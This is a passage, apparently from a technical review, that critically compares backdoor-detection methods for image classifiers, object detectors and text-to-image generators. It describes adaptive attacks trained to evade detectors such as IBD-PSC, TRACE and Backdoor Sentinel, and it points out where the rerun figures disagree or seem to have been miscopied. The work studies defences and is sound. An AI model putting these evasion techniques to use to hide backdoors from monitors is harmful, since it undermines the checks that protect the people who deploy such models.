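The first attack that Hou and colleagues tried on IBD-PSC trains the model to classify clean images correctly even when its parameters are scaled up, and leaves the trigger unchanged. If clean images keep their labels with high confidence under this scaling, IBD-PSC cannot distinguish them from triggered ones.

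They tried four weights on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, WaNet and BATT. The table covers the ordinary attacks and those trained with the largest and smallest weights, where a weight is the added term's share of the total loss.

| Attack | Added term | IBD-PSC's AUROC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 1.000 | 92.9% | 100% |
| BadNets | 80% | 0.992 | 77.5% | 99.2% |
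| BadNets | 1% | 0.996 | 89.1% | 99.6% |
| WaNet | None | 0.984 | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| WaNet | 80% | 0.947 | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| WaNet | 1% | 0.819 | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| BATT | None | 0.999 | 93.9% | 100% |
| BATT | 80% | 0.986 | 85.1% | 98.6% |
| BATT | 1% | 0.979 | 83.1% | 98.1% |

At the two weights in between, the AUROC never fell below 0.931. Only WaNet at the smallest weight came close to evading detection, with an AUROC of 0.819.

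Hou and colleagues credit the search that chooses which layers to enlarge. The attacker trains against a model with a fixed number of enlarged layers, but the defender runs the search on the finished model. On an ordinary backdoored model, the search stopped at 10 layers. On a model trained with the adaptive attack, enlarging 10 layers caused too few errors on clean images, so the search continued to 15 and reached earlier layers that the attacker had not trained against.

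Hou and colleagues did not test whether an attack can make the search run out of layers. If the search stops at 15, the five enlarged models use 15 to 19 of ResNet-18's 20 layers, but if an attacker pushed it to 17, the fifth model would need 21. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could also rerun the search during training and update the number of layers they train against, or train against many numbers of layers at once. Hou and colleagues' attacker does neither, although they call their setting the worst case.

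The AUROCs are also strangely close to the attack success rates, differing by less than 0.01 in 11 of the 12 adaptive results. For WaNet, for example, the AUROC was 0.819 and the success rate was 81.3%. Someone may have copied the wrong column, in which case it is unclear which numbers are right.

A triggered image that fails to fool the original model starts with its true label, but enlarging the parameters might activate the trigger and move the prediction to the target label. Confidence in the true label would then fall sharply, and the image would score below nearly all clean ones. If so, $A_{\text{fail}}$ would be about 0 instead of 0.5, and a detector that caught every working trigger would have an AUROC equal to the attack success rate. The WaNet result would then mean that the attack became weaker, not that it evaded detection. Hou and colleagues removed failed images in their tests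 with low poisoning rates, but do not say whether they did so here.

### Lowering the confidence in triggered images

Hou and colleagues' second design trains the enlarged model to give triggered images a confidence of only 0.8 in the target label. IBD-PSC's threshold is 0.9, so a model that met this aim exactly would get every triggered image past the filter. F1 at the fixed threshold is a better measure of this failure than AUROC, which could stay high because triggered images at 0.8 could still rank above clean ones at 0.3.

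The attack did not achieve this. At the smallest of three values for the weighting factor, F1 was 0.924 for BadNets, 0.956 for WaNet and 0.982 for BATT, while clean accuracy had already fallen to 83.2% for BadNets and 74.5% for BATT. At the largest value, clean accuracy was 46.3% for BATT and 10.1% for BadNets, which is about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve and too low for anyone to deploy the model.

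WaNet degraded less, keeping 85.2% clean accuracy and 89.1% attack success at the largest value. IBD-PSC detected it with an AUROC of 0.887 and an F1 of 0.895. Hou and colleagues did not report detection scores for the models whose clean accuracy fell below 70%, so those models are not evidence that the attack can evade IBD-PSC, even by making the classifier unusable.

Two other variants failed earlier. One trained the enlarged model to give triggered images their true label, and the model never learned the backdoor. The other trained it to give them a wrong label other than the target, which reduced clean accuracy by more than 30 points even when this objective had a very small weight.

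The first of these is the counterpart of the attack that defeated SCALE-UP, in which the model learned to give brightened triggered images their true label. The results may differ because brightening changes the input, so a network can learn one response to a normal picture and another to an overexposed one. When the parameters are enlarged instead, the picture stays the same and the two models differ only by a factor of 1.5 in some layers, so it is hard to make their predictions differ. This would be an advantage of IBD-PSC, but the evidence comes from a few training runs on one dataset, and Hou and colleagues did not try combining their two main designs.

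### What evasion costs the attacker

Papers on other detectors also argue that evasion weakens the attack. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) tests TRACE, its detector for models that locate objects in pictures, against an attack trained with a term much like Liu and colleagues'. The attack partly evaded TRACE but lost much of its effectiveness.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models that measures how often the main model accepts text proposed by a smaller "draft" model. A trigger normally lowers that acceptance rate, but an attacker can weaken this signal by training the backdoored model to stay closer to the draft model. The paper concludes that attacks that strongly suppress the signal also lose much of their success. In one setting, however, the AUROC was only 0.557 and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, almost the same figures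 as for SSBA against TeCo.

Training an attack to evade these detectors could plausibly weaken it, because they respond to differences between triggered and clean inputs, and the attack itself is one such difference. But the attacker has to remove only the differences the detector measures, which may have little to do with whether the trigger changes the label at normal brightness or without corruption. How much the attack weakens depends on the trigger, the weight given to evasion in training, and the dataset.

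An attacker can also try many combinations and keep the best, so the smallest drawback matters more than the average one. In all three detector papers, the researchers tested only a few combinations. In two cases, SSBA against TeCo and WaNet against IBD-PSC, the AUROC was lowest at the smallest weight they tried, which suggests they stopped before finding the strongest attack. Researchers with no stake in the detectors have more reason to keep looking for stronger attacks, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces one, Grond, that neither SCALE-UP nor IBD-PSC could detect.

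## 2025 and 2026: how the detectors score when other researchers run them

Most of the detection scores so far come from the detectors' designers. Other researchers have since rerun all three detectors, usually as baselines for their own new ones. Hou and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2024, when they ran SCALE-UP and TeCo alongside IBD-PSC. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reran TeCo, and *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC.

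These teams are not fully independent. Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo co-wrote all three papers, and Yiming Li co-wrote both SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. Researchers who present a new detector also have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals.

TED-LaST and TED++ both extend TED, a 2024 detector. At each layer of the network, TED ranks clean images by how close their features are to the input's and records the rank of the first one with the predicted label. A real deer image has other deer nearby at almost every layer, while a frog image with a trigger that makes the network predict "deer" tends to have deer nearby only in the later layers.

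### SCALE-UP holds up on patches but not on WaNet

The table gives SCALE-UP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from Guo and colleagues' original paper, Hou and colleagues' 2024 rerun, and Le and colleagues' 2025 rerun.

| Attack | Original | 2024 rerun | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.969 | – |
| Label-Consistent | 0.947 | 0.943 | – |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | – |
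| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Trigger for one source class | 0.971 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| IAD | – | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| Blend | – | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| Adap-Patch | – | 0.941 | 0.796 |

In 2024, Hou and colleagues reproduced four of the original results to within 0.01, even though they used a smaller ResNet, data augmentation and a different implementation of the detector. The gap on WaNet therefore probably has a more specific cause than a general fault in the rerun.

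Hou and colleagues trained WaNet models at five poisoning rates from 2% to 10%, and SCALE-UP scored between 0.672 and 0.766 on all of them, so bad luck in training does not explain the gap. Data augmentation alone does not explain it either, because Pal and colleagues used none and still measured 0.726, although they scored training images and used more multipliers. WaNet's "noise mode" is another possible cause, but Hou and colleagues believe that Pal and colleagues left it off.

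Network depth remains a possible cause, since Guo and colleagues used ResNet-34 in their first experiments and both reruns used ResNet-18. No one has tested this by varying only the depth. *RPP*'s detection and false-alarm rates for WaNet suggest an AUROC of at least about 0.82. The original 0.918 is the highest of five measurements, so a defender should expect a lower score.

The difference is even larger for triggers that work on only one source class, but the attacks may not have been the same. Both reruns used TaCT, which adds triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The model then has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger, and brightening can destroy the features of that class. If Guo and colleagues' attack left out these images, their model could have relied on the trigger alone.

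Guo and colleagues had warned that SCALE-UP might fail on GTSRB, and Le and colleagues confirmed it. SCALE-UP's AUROC averaged 0.604 over nine attacks on that dataset. It scored about 0.9 on BadNets, IAD and Adap-Patch, but only 0.301 on WaNet and 0.215 on Trojan. In those two cases, triggered traffic signs lost their label more easily than clean ones did, so the test tended to rate clean signs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

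The misprinted CIFAR-10 average in Hou and colleagues' paper also makes SCALE-UP look worse than TeCo. With the correct averages, SCALE-UP is slightly ahead, at 0.874 against 0.867. On their ImageNet subset, TeCo does lead, with an average of 0.904 against 0.747. However, SCALE-UP's result for WaNet on that subset looks like a copying error, because its AUROC (0.563) and F1 (0.356) are both identical to STRIP's.

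### TeCo depends on the model and the threshold

TeCo's AUROC for the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.935 on PreActResNet18 to 0.675 when Hou and colleagues ran it on the closely related ResNet-18. Its AUROC for BadNets rose from 0.911 to 0.998 with the same change of network. Hou and colleagues used TeCo's published code, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain the drop on Blend.

TeCo scored 0.917 against Blend on GTSRB and 0.958 on the ImageNet subset in the same study, so it does not have a general problem with Blend. The low score may come from one unusual model, but we can't tell because Hou and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training.

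Their F1 scores for TeCo were poor even where its AUROC was fairly high. For BATT on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC ranged from 0.803 to 0.914 as the poisoning rate changed, but its F1 stayed between 0.673 and 0.685. A detector that flags every input gets an F1 of 0.667 on a test set that is half triggered and half clean. The threshold was probably so low that TeCo flagged nearly everything, even though its scores ranked the images fairly well.

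Mo and colleagues tested TeCo at a much stricter threshold and got far worse results. They trained ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-18 despite the higher number, with the Adaptive-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks. The last two columns of the table follow from the precision and F1 they report on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images.

| Dataset | Attack | Precision | F1 | Triggered caught | Clean flagged |
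|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 90.8% | 64.6% | 50% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 22.1% | 2.5% | 1% | 5% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend | 16.8% | 1.9% | 1% | 5% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 50.6% | 8.9% | 5% | 5% |

In two of the four cases, TeCo flagged clean images about four or five times as often as triggered ones. Hou and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.947 and an F1 of 0.948 for Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10.

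The AUROC alone does not contradict the 2.5%. If nearly every triggered image scored just below the top 5% of clean images, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would catch almost none of them, yet the AUROC could still be about 0.95. It is more likely that the models differed. A trigger that survives every corruption gets the lowest possible TeCo score, so a model with a very robust trigger could produce results like those in the table.

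Mo and colleagues also built 12 attacks by combining three ways of hiding a trigger: adding triggered training images with correct labels, using only part of the trigger in training, and making the target label depend on the source class or the trigger's strength. They ran each attack on both datasets. TeCo's F1 was below 2% in 11 of the 24 cases and never above 57.7%, while TED-LaST's was at least 85% in every case. TED-LaST was given 200 clean images per class, whereas TeCo does not use any.

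They attribute TeCo's failures to attacks that blend triggered images with clean ones inside the network. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TeCo also failed on the version with none of the three tricks. That attack added an ordinary 6×6 patch to 1% of the training data, and TeCo caught only 18% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images. In Hou and colleagues' tests with 2% of the data poisoned, TeCo detected BadNets with an F1 of 0.916.

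The classifiers' accuracy may have affected these results. Mo and colleagues' 12 CIFAR-10 models labelled between 77.9% and 86.4% of clean images correctly, while the models in Hou and colleagues' main tests labelled about 93% to 95% correctly. A weaker classifier may respond less evenly to corruption, which would raise the scores of clean images and make triggered images harder to distinguish from them. Running TeCo on ordinary ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 models with the same patch would separate the network's effect from the attack's.

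### IBD-PSC fails when the trigger needs a particular source class

Le and colleagues tested IBD-PSC with ResNet-18, the network its designers had used, but do not state their poisoning rates. The table compares their AUROCs with the original ones.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: original | Rerun | GTSRB: original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Blend | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.912 |
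| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.886 |
| IAD | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.963 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.886 | – | 0.971 |
| TaCT | 0.986 | 0.834 | – | 0.488 |
| Adaptive-Blend | – | 0.859 | – | 0.864 |
| Trojan | – | 0.965 | – | 0.958 |
| SSDT | – | 0.485 | – | 0.531 |

The rerun gives nearly the same results as before for the common attacks on CIFAR-10. This is the best evidence that IBD-PSC works against them, although two of its designers took part in the rerun.

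Failed triggers may explain the lower scores on Adap-Patch and Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10. Both attacks succeeded only 87% of the time there, and Le and colleagues do not say whether they removed the images on which the trigger failed. As with the adaptive attacks on IBD-PSC, keeping those images could lower the AUROC to about the success rate of 0.87, which is close to the 0.886 and 0.859 they measured.

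The same argument does not work for TaCT and SSDT, which succeeded at least 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. SSDT's trigger works only on images from certain classes and changes from image to image. Like all-to-all attacks, both probably weaken the test because the label depends on the image's own class as well as the trigger. SSDT also reduced SCALE-UP to chance, with AUROCs of 0.497 on CIFAR-10 and 0.510 on GTSRB.

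It is less clear why IBD-PSC's AUROC for TaCT was 0.986 in one study and 0.834 in another, when both used the same dataset and type of network. The number of source classes and the share of correctly labelled triggered images could both matter, but neither paper gives enough detail to compare the studies on these points.

On GTSRB, IBD-PSC's fixed threshold of 0.9 was a bigger problem than how it ranked images. Its AUROC for Blend fell only from 0.953 to 0.912, but its F1 fell from 0.928 to 0.361. If it flagged about 6% of clean images, as it had on ordinary GTSRB models, it caught fewer than a quarter of the triggered ones. At the same false positive rate, its F1 of 0.094 for Adaptive-Blend would mean that a defender using the recommended settings caught only about 5% of triggered images, despite an AUROC of 0.864.

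### How much better TED++ is

Le and colleagues conclude that TED++ is the most robust and effective input-level detector available. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.967, compared with 0.888 for IBD-PSC and 0.768 for SCALE-UP. Almost all of its lead over IBD-PSC comes from two attacks, TaCT and SSDT. Without them, the averages are 0.957 for TED++ and 0.953 for IBD-PSC. SSDT comes from the paper that introduced TED.

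The pattern on Tiny ImageNet is similar. Le and colleagues write that IBD-PSC failed there and TED++ did not, but IBD-PSC did better on three of the four attacks:

| Attack | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.882 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.960 |
| Trojan | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| SSDT | 0.335 | 0.792 |

TED++ is probably the better choice if the attacker may use a source-specific trigger. It needs only a few clean images per class (five in these tests) but, like IBD-PSC, requires white-box access.

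The TED++ results also seem to come from very few images. Every AUROC for TED++ on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison is an exact multiple of 1/2,500, which is what a test with 50 triggered and 50 clean images would produce, since it compares 2,500 pairs. The results for SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC do not follow this pattern, so those detectors were probably tested on a larger set. With 50 images of each kind, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, and one false alarm changes the false positive rate by two percentage points. The gaps on the source-specific attacks are far too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences could be.

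Errors in the printed averages again favour the new detector. Le and colleagues report an average F1 for TED++ of 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on GTSRB, but the individual scores average 0.921 and 0.914. The averages for SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC are correct, and TED++ still has the highest average F1 after the correction.

### Backdoors without an added pattern

All of these attacks alter the picture. A semantic backdoor instead responds to a feature that can occur naturally, such as racing stripes on a car. The attacker does not have to edit the picture at run time, so there may be no artificial pattern for a detector to find.

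In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors triggered by an entire kind of image that does not belong to the task. In one of their models, the class "horse" also contained pictures of fruit and vegetables. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority orders a model from a company and checks whether the company has added such a backdoor.

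The authority does not know what the trigger is, so it cannot test triggered images. Berta and colleagues therefore turned SCALE-UP into a detector for whole models. They computed its score for many images, combined each model's scores into one number and flagged the model if that number passed a threshold. They tried test images, training images and images generated to resemble a possible trigger.

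They scored the detectors with Youden's J, the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. Each test used 14 clean and 14 backdoored ResNet-18 models, trained on either CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Some models had ordinary training and others adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input.

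SCALE-UP's J ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 over 18 combinations of models and images, and averaged 0.25. These figures overstate its performance because Berta and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same 28 models. Choosing the threshold this way would give an average J of 0.20 even if the scores were random. They also picked the best of four ways to combine the scores, which raises the J expected by chance further. The best results, 0.50 on ordinary Imagenette models, may reflect a weak signal, but the results as a whole are hard to distinguish from chance.

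Their own method compares the suspect model's outputs with those of clean models that the authority has trained. With test images, its J was between 0.86 and 1.00 on the same groups of models. The method requires the full training data and the exact training procedure. The authority has both because it ordered the model, but a customer who buys a finished classifier has neither.

The experiment does not show whether SCALE-UP would flag a picture of fruit sent to the backdoored model, which is the task SCALE-UP was designed for. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the model learned fruit from a large and varied set of pictures, much as it learned horses, and so may not depend on a single dominant feature that survives brightening. Scoring the fruit pictures and ordinary horses on the same models would settle the question.

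### What such comparisons can establish

Results vary widely even for STRIP, the older detector that most of these papers use as a baseline. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.989, Hou and colleagues measured 0.931, and Le and colleagues measured 0.641. For Blend, Pal and colleagues measured 0.996 on training images, while the two reruns produced 0.453 and 0.739. Because results for the same detector differ this much, a gap of 0.05 between two detectors in different papers is very weak evidence that one is better.

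Abad and colleagues found that this problem affects backdoor research generally. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. Most researchers used ResNets and older attacks with visible triggers. The reruns of SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC share several of these weaknesses. They rely mainly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and all use ResNets.

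Which detector scores best can also depend on the attacks used. Abad and colleagues recommend using attacks that hide in different places, because a trigger can be hard to see in the picture but obvious in the network's features (their example is WaNet), or the reverse (Adaptive-Blend). They describe Grond, which evaded both SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, as hidden in the picture, the features and the parameters. Only 9 of the 183 papers they reviewed reported any measure of how well an attack was hidden.

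They write in their introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, but by their own count about 58% of defences were tested this way. That figure includes papers whose adaptive attacks were weak, and in the detectors' own papers, an adaptive attack's success depends heavily on a single weight in the attacker's loss.

Abad and colleagues also ran SCALE-UP, as one of 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four network architectures including a vision transformer, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. On CIFAR-100, SCALE-UP often preserved clean accuracy but left the attack success rate high. Attack success rate is a more practical measure than AUROC because it counts the triggered inputs that the model still assigns to the attacker's target class at the threshold in use. Its dependence on the threshold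 also makes the result hard to compare with the others, since a high rate could come from a poor threshold or a poor ranking of the inputs.

A rerun could settle these disagreements by testing every detector on the same trained models and images, repeating the training several times, and setting each threshold to give the same false positive rate on clean images. Mo and colleagues came closest to matching the false positive rates, with about 5% for TeCo and a target of 5% for TED-LaST, though a 5% rate would still block one clean image in twenty.

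## 2025 and 2026: the same idea in object detectors and image generators

SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC all need a model that gives each image one label, because they check what happens to that label. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and an image generator returns a picture. To apply the idea to these models, researchers had to decide again what to disturb, which outputs to compare and what clean data to compare them with.

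Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that defences for classifiers do not transfer to object detection because they assume a single label. Their method avoids this problem by scanning the whole detector with clean images before deployment.

### Objects that appear and vanish

A backdoored object detector may report a person who is not there, miss a person who is, or give every object in the scene the wrong class. When it misses an object, it outputs no label for the defender to check.

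*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, the paper that introduced TRACE, also tried SCALE-UP and TeCo on detectors with seven kinds of backdoor. Over six combinations of detector and dataset, SCALE-UP's average AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.48 and TeCo's was between 0.55 and 0.60. SCALE-UP scored only 0.28 to 0.37 on the attack whose trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, so brightening disturbed triggered images more than clean ones. Brightening may have broken the trigger by making one of the two objects unrecognisable.

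TRACE changes the background and the foreground separately. For the background test, the defender faintly blends 30 unrelated scenes into the image, one at a time (at 15% opacity in the researchers' illustration), and records how much the confidence in each detected object varies. Detectors rely on context, so they assign lower confidence to a car in the sky than to one on a road. A trigger that the model detects as a person doesn't depend on context, so its confidence barely changes. The image's score is the lowest variance among its detected objects.

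Stop signs are a problem for this test because they all look alike, and detectors recognise them confidently against any background. The defender therefore ignores objects that closely resemble a public reference picture of their class.

The foreground test makes use of the same property of stop signs. The defender pastes one at many positions in the image. In a clean image the detector finds it almost everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, confidence in the stop sign drops sharply, and when the sign covers the trigger, the hidden objects can reappear. Triggered images are thus more stable than clean ones when the background changes and less stable when the foreground does. TRACE combines the two variances as

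$$\mathrm{TRACE}(x)=\sigma(V_{\text{foreground}})-\sigma(V_{\text{background}}),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

and flags the image if the result is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0, this simply means that the foreground variance is the larger of the two. The terms don't carry equal weight, however. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25 and the background term can only range from 0.50 to 0.56. The foreground term also counts newly appearing objects and has no such limit.

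TRACE averaged an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 over the same six combinations, with the lowest average for DETR, a transformer-based detector. The best competitor, Detector Cleanse, averaged 0.63 to 0.66. TRACE did worst on the trigger made of two ordinary objects, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85.

Such triggers also defeat Detector Cleanse, which overlays features of other classes on each detected object and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a spatial relation, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. Detector Cleanse caught 5 of 30 triggered images when the attack changed the person's class and 1 of 30 when it hid the person from the detector. The researchers think the overlaid features break the relation and switch the backdoor off before the test can measure it. They did not try TRACE, whose faint backgrounds would at least leave the person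 and umbrella in place.

The adaptive attack on TRACE trains the model to keep both variances the same with and without the trigger. At the largest weight, TRACE's AUROC fell to about 0.6 for all three attacks, which succeeded between 58% and 73% of the time. For the attack that hides objects, a weight five times smaller worked better for the attacker, with an AUROC of 0.576 and a 75% success rate.

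TRACE needs the model's confidence scores, but no training data or access to parameters. With the recommended settings, the defender submits about 80 altered copies of each image, slightly more than TeCo's maximum of 75.

### Several pictures from one prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a written prompt. The trigger is usually a word, phrase or unusual character in the prompt. It may replace the whole picture with a fixed one, or make a smaller change, such as turning a dog into a cat, adding a patch or changing the style.

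*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the original finding almost directly to image generators. The defender adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates a picture from each version and measures how similar the pictures are. Clean prompts should give varied pictures, while triggered ones keep producing the attacker's target. For models that work from noise alone, the defender perturbs the starting noise instead. Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 0.90 for models that take prompts and nearly 1 for those that work from noise alone. Their supporting theorem assumes that clean pictures vary more than triggered ones.

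That assumption fails if the attack changes only part of the picture. For example, a triggered prompt can produce cats in as many different settings as a clean prompt produces dogs. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the part that stays the same. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture, and the defender compares the list with the prompt to find extra or missing objects. The defender then removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five more pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists.

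BlackMirror averaged an F1 of 0.895 and a false positive rate of 15.1% over eight attack settings, compared with 0.723 and 48.8% for UFID. Without its persistence check, BlackMirror flagged 93.1% of clean prompts, because generators often add a tree or leave out an umbrella even when they have no backdoor. UFID was still better against an attack that always produces the same picture, where it raised no false alarms and BlackMirror flagged 28% of clean prompts.

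### Scaling the attention between words and picture

SET, from *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, takes SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC as its models but multiplies something inside the generator. In cross-attention, each position in the picture gets a score for every word in the prompt. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives a weighted average of the words' content. If $S$ holds the scores and $V$ the content, SET changes the response from $\mathrm{softmax}(S)V$ to

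$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V.$$

A factor $\lambda$ below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring ones. In this example, two words have scores of 2 and 1 and contents of 1 and 0.

| Factor | Weight on first word | Weight on second word | Squared shift in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.033 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
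| 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.072 |

Large factors saturate the weights here, much as brightening saturates pixels, because no weight can exceed 1. They remain informative when scores are close. For example, if the two scores differed by only 0.1, the first word's weight would be 0.67 at a factor of 7 and 0.88 at a factor of 20.

To check a prompt, the defender does the following:

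1. Run the first five denoising steps normally and record the responses of selected cross-attention layers.
2. Repeat this with factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and compute the mean squared shift for each factor, step and layer.
3. Standardise this list of shifts, using its mean and standard deviation over 1,000 clean prompts.
4. Feed the list into a small network $g$, trained to place the clean prompts close to a fixed centre $c$.
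5. Flag the prompt if it lands outside a radius $r$ learned from the same clean prompts.

The score is the squared distance from the centre $c$, $s(x)=\|g(\tilde f(x))-c\|^2$, where $\tilde f(x)$ is the standardised list. The defender flags the prompt if $s(x)>r^2$. The defender also scales self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, but measures only the cross-attention responses.

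The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Attack | How the attacker plants it | SET: AUROC | SET: accuracy | UFID: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Altered text encoder | 0.996 | 97.9% | 0.374 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fine-tuned denoising network | 0.996 | 96.9% | 0.999 |
| BadT2I | Poisoned training data | 0.999 | 99.3% | 0.287 |
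| EvilEdit | Edited cross-attention weights | 0.834 | 65.1% | 0.490 |
| IBA | Altered text encoder, with sentence structure as the trigger | 0.929 | 64.9% | 0.137 |
| Average | | 0.951 | 84.8% | 0.457 |

The next-best detector averaged 0.860. But SET's learned radius worked poorly on the two hardest attacks. Its accuracy on IBA was 64.9% on a balanced test, so the share of triggered prompts it caught was only about 30 percentage points above the share of clean prompts it flagged. The AUROC of 0.929 means that a better threshold existed, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to find it.

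The EvilEdit result is also hard to interpret. The trigger was "beautiful cat", so all the triggered prompts mentioned cats, while the clean ones were a random sample of captions. A detector could score well by recognising prompts about cats. Clean prompts containing "cat" but not "beautiful" would have ruled this out.

A more serious concern is that the results depend heavily on the exact settings. The average AUROC was 0.951 with 1,000 clean prompts, but 0.618 with 800, 0.445 with 1,200 and 0.701 with 1,500. The researchers suggest that extra prompts add variation and enlarge the region that counts as clean. A larger radius alone cannot explain the drop, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of distances. The training objective may contribute, since a network could minimise it by putting every prompt exactly at the centre. The method is not ready for use, because it fails when the defender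 adds 200 clean prompts. Its default settings may fit these five attacks by luck.

Leaving self-attention unscaled reduced the AUROC to 0.338, and multiplying the attention weights after softmax reduced it to 0.457. The second version is closer to IBD-PSC's enlargement, but it increases every word's contribution without changing the balance between words.

Triggered prompts usually shifted more than clean ones, but the direction of the difference depends on the attack, so SET checks for a difference in either direction. The paper's theorem doesn't specify a direction either. It shows that for factors $\lambda$ close to 1, the average shift is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ is a constant for each class of prompt. The average shifts differ if clean and triggered prompts have different constants, which the theorem assumes and does not derive from the backdoor. The researchers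 acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover factors as far from 1 as 0.2 or 20.

They mention gains in "adaptive settings" in their introduction but report no attack designed to evade SET and no running time. If each factor needs its own run, the check adds 25 denoising steps, half as many as generating a typical 50-step image takes. The defender also needs white-box access.

### Comparing one denoising step with the next

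Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, disturb nothing. At every denoising step $t$, the generator predicts the noise in the current picture, and the defender compares that prediction with the one at the neighbouring step. For a prompt $p$, the temporal noise consistency is

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(p)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(p),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(p)\big),$$

where $\hat\epsilon_t(p)$ is the predicted noise and MSE is the mean squared difference. Despite the name, a higher value means less consistency. Clean prompts gave steady curves, while triggered ones produced spikes at certain steps, which the researchers attribute to the backdoor pulling the picture away from its normal path. Triggered prompts are therefore less stable by this measure.

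The defender computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step from 500 clean prompts, and flags a prompt if its value exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any step in the first 60% of the process. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the most variable step to 6 at the least variable. A fixed multiplier of 2.5 would raise too many false alarms. If the values were normally distributed and independent across steps, about 17% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold at least once in 30 steps.

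| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 93.8% | 0.967 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 91.2% | 0.958 |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | 1.000 |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 0.804 |
| Personalised backdoor | 74.9% | 0.813 |
| Average | 86.1% | 0.908 |

The EvilEdit test has the same flaw as SET's test, because all the triggered prompts contained "beautiful dog" and none of the clean ones mentioned dogs. On the larger SDXL model, the average AUROC over four attacks fell to 0.825. Stable Diffusion 3 works differently, so Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of the picture instead of noise predictions. Their average AUROC on the two BadT2I attacks was 0.876.

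These figures can't be used to rank the method against SET, because the same detector scored very differently in the two sets of experiments. One version of T2IShield, which inspects attention patterns, scored 0.998 on BadT2I in the SET experiments but 0.514 and 0.578 on the two versions of BadT2I tested here, although both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from the same dataset.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to evade their detector:

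- **Smoother predictions.** They trained the backdoored model to make neighbouring noise predictions as similar as possible. Detection got worse as they increased the weight on this goal, but so did the pictures, with or without the trigger. The penalty is needlessly crude, because predictions change from step to step on clean prompts too. An attacker only needs triggered prompts to look as variable as clean ones, and the researchers did not test that goal.
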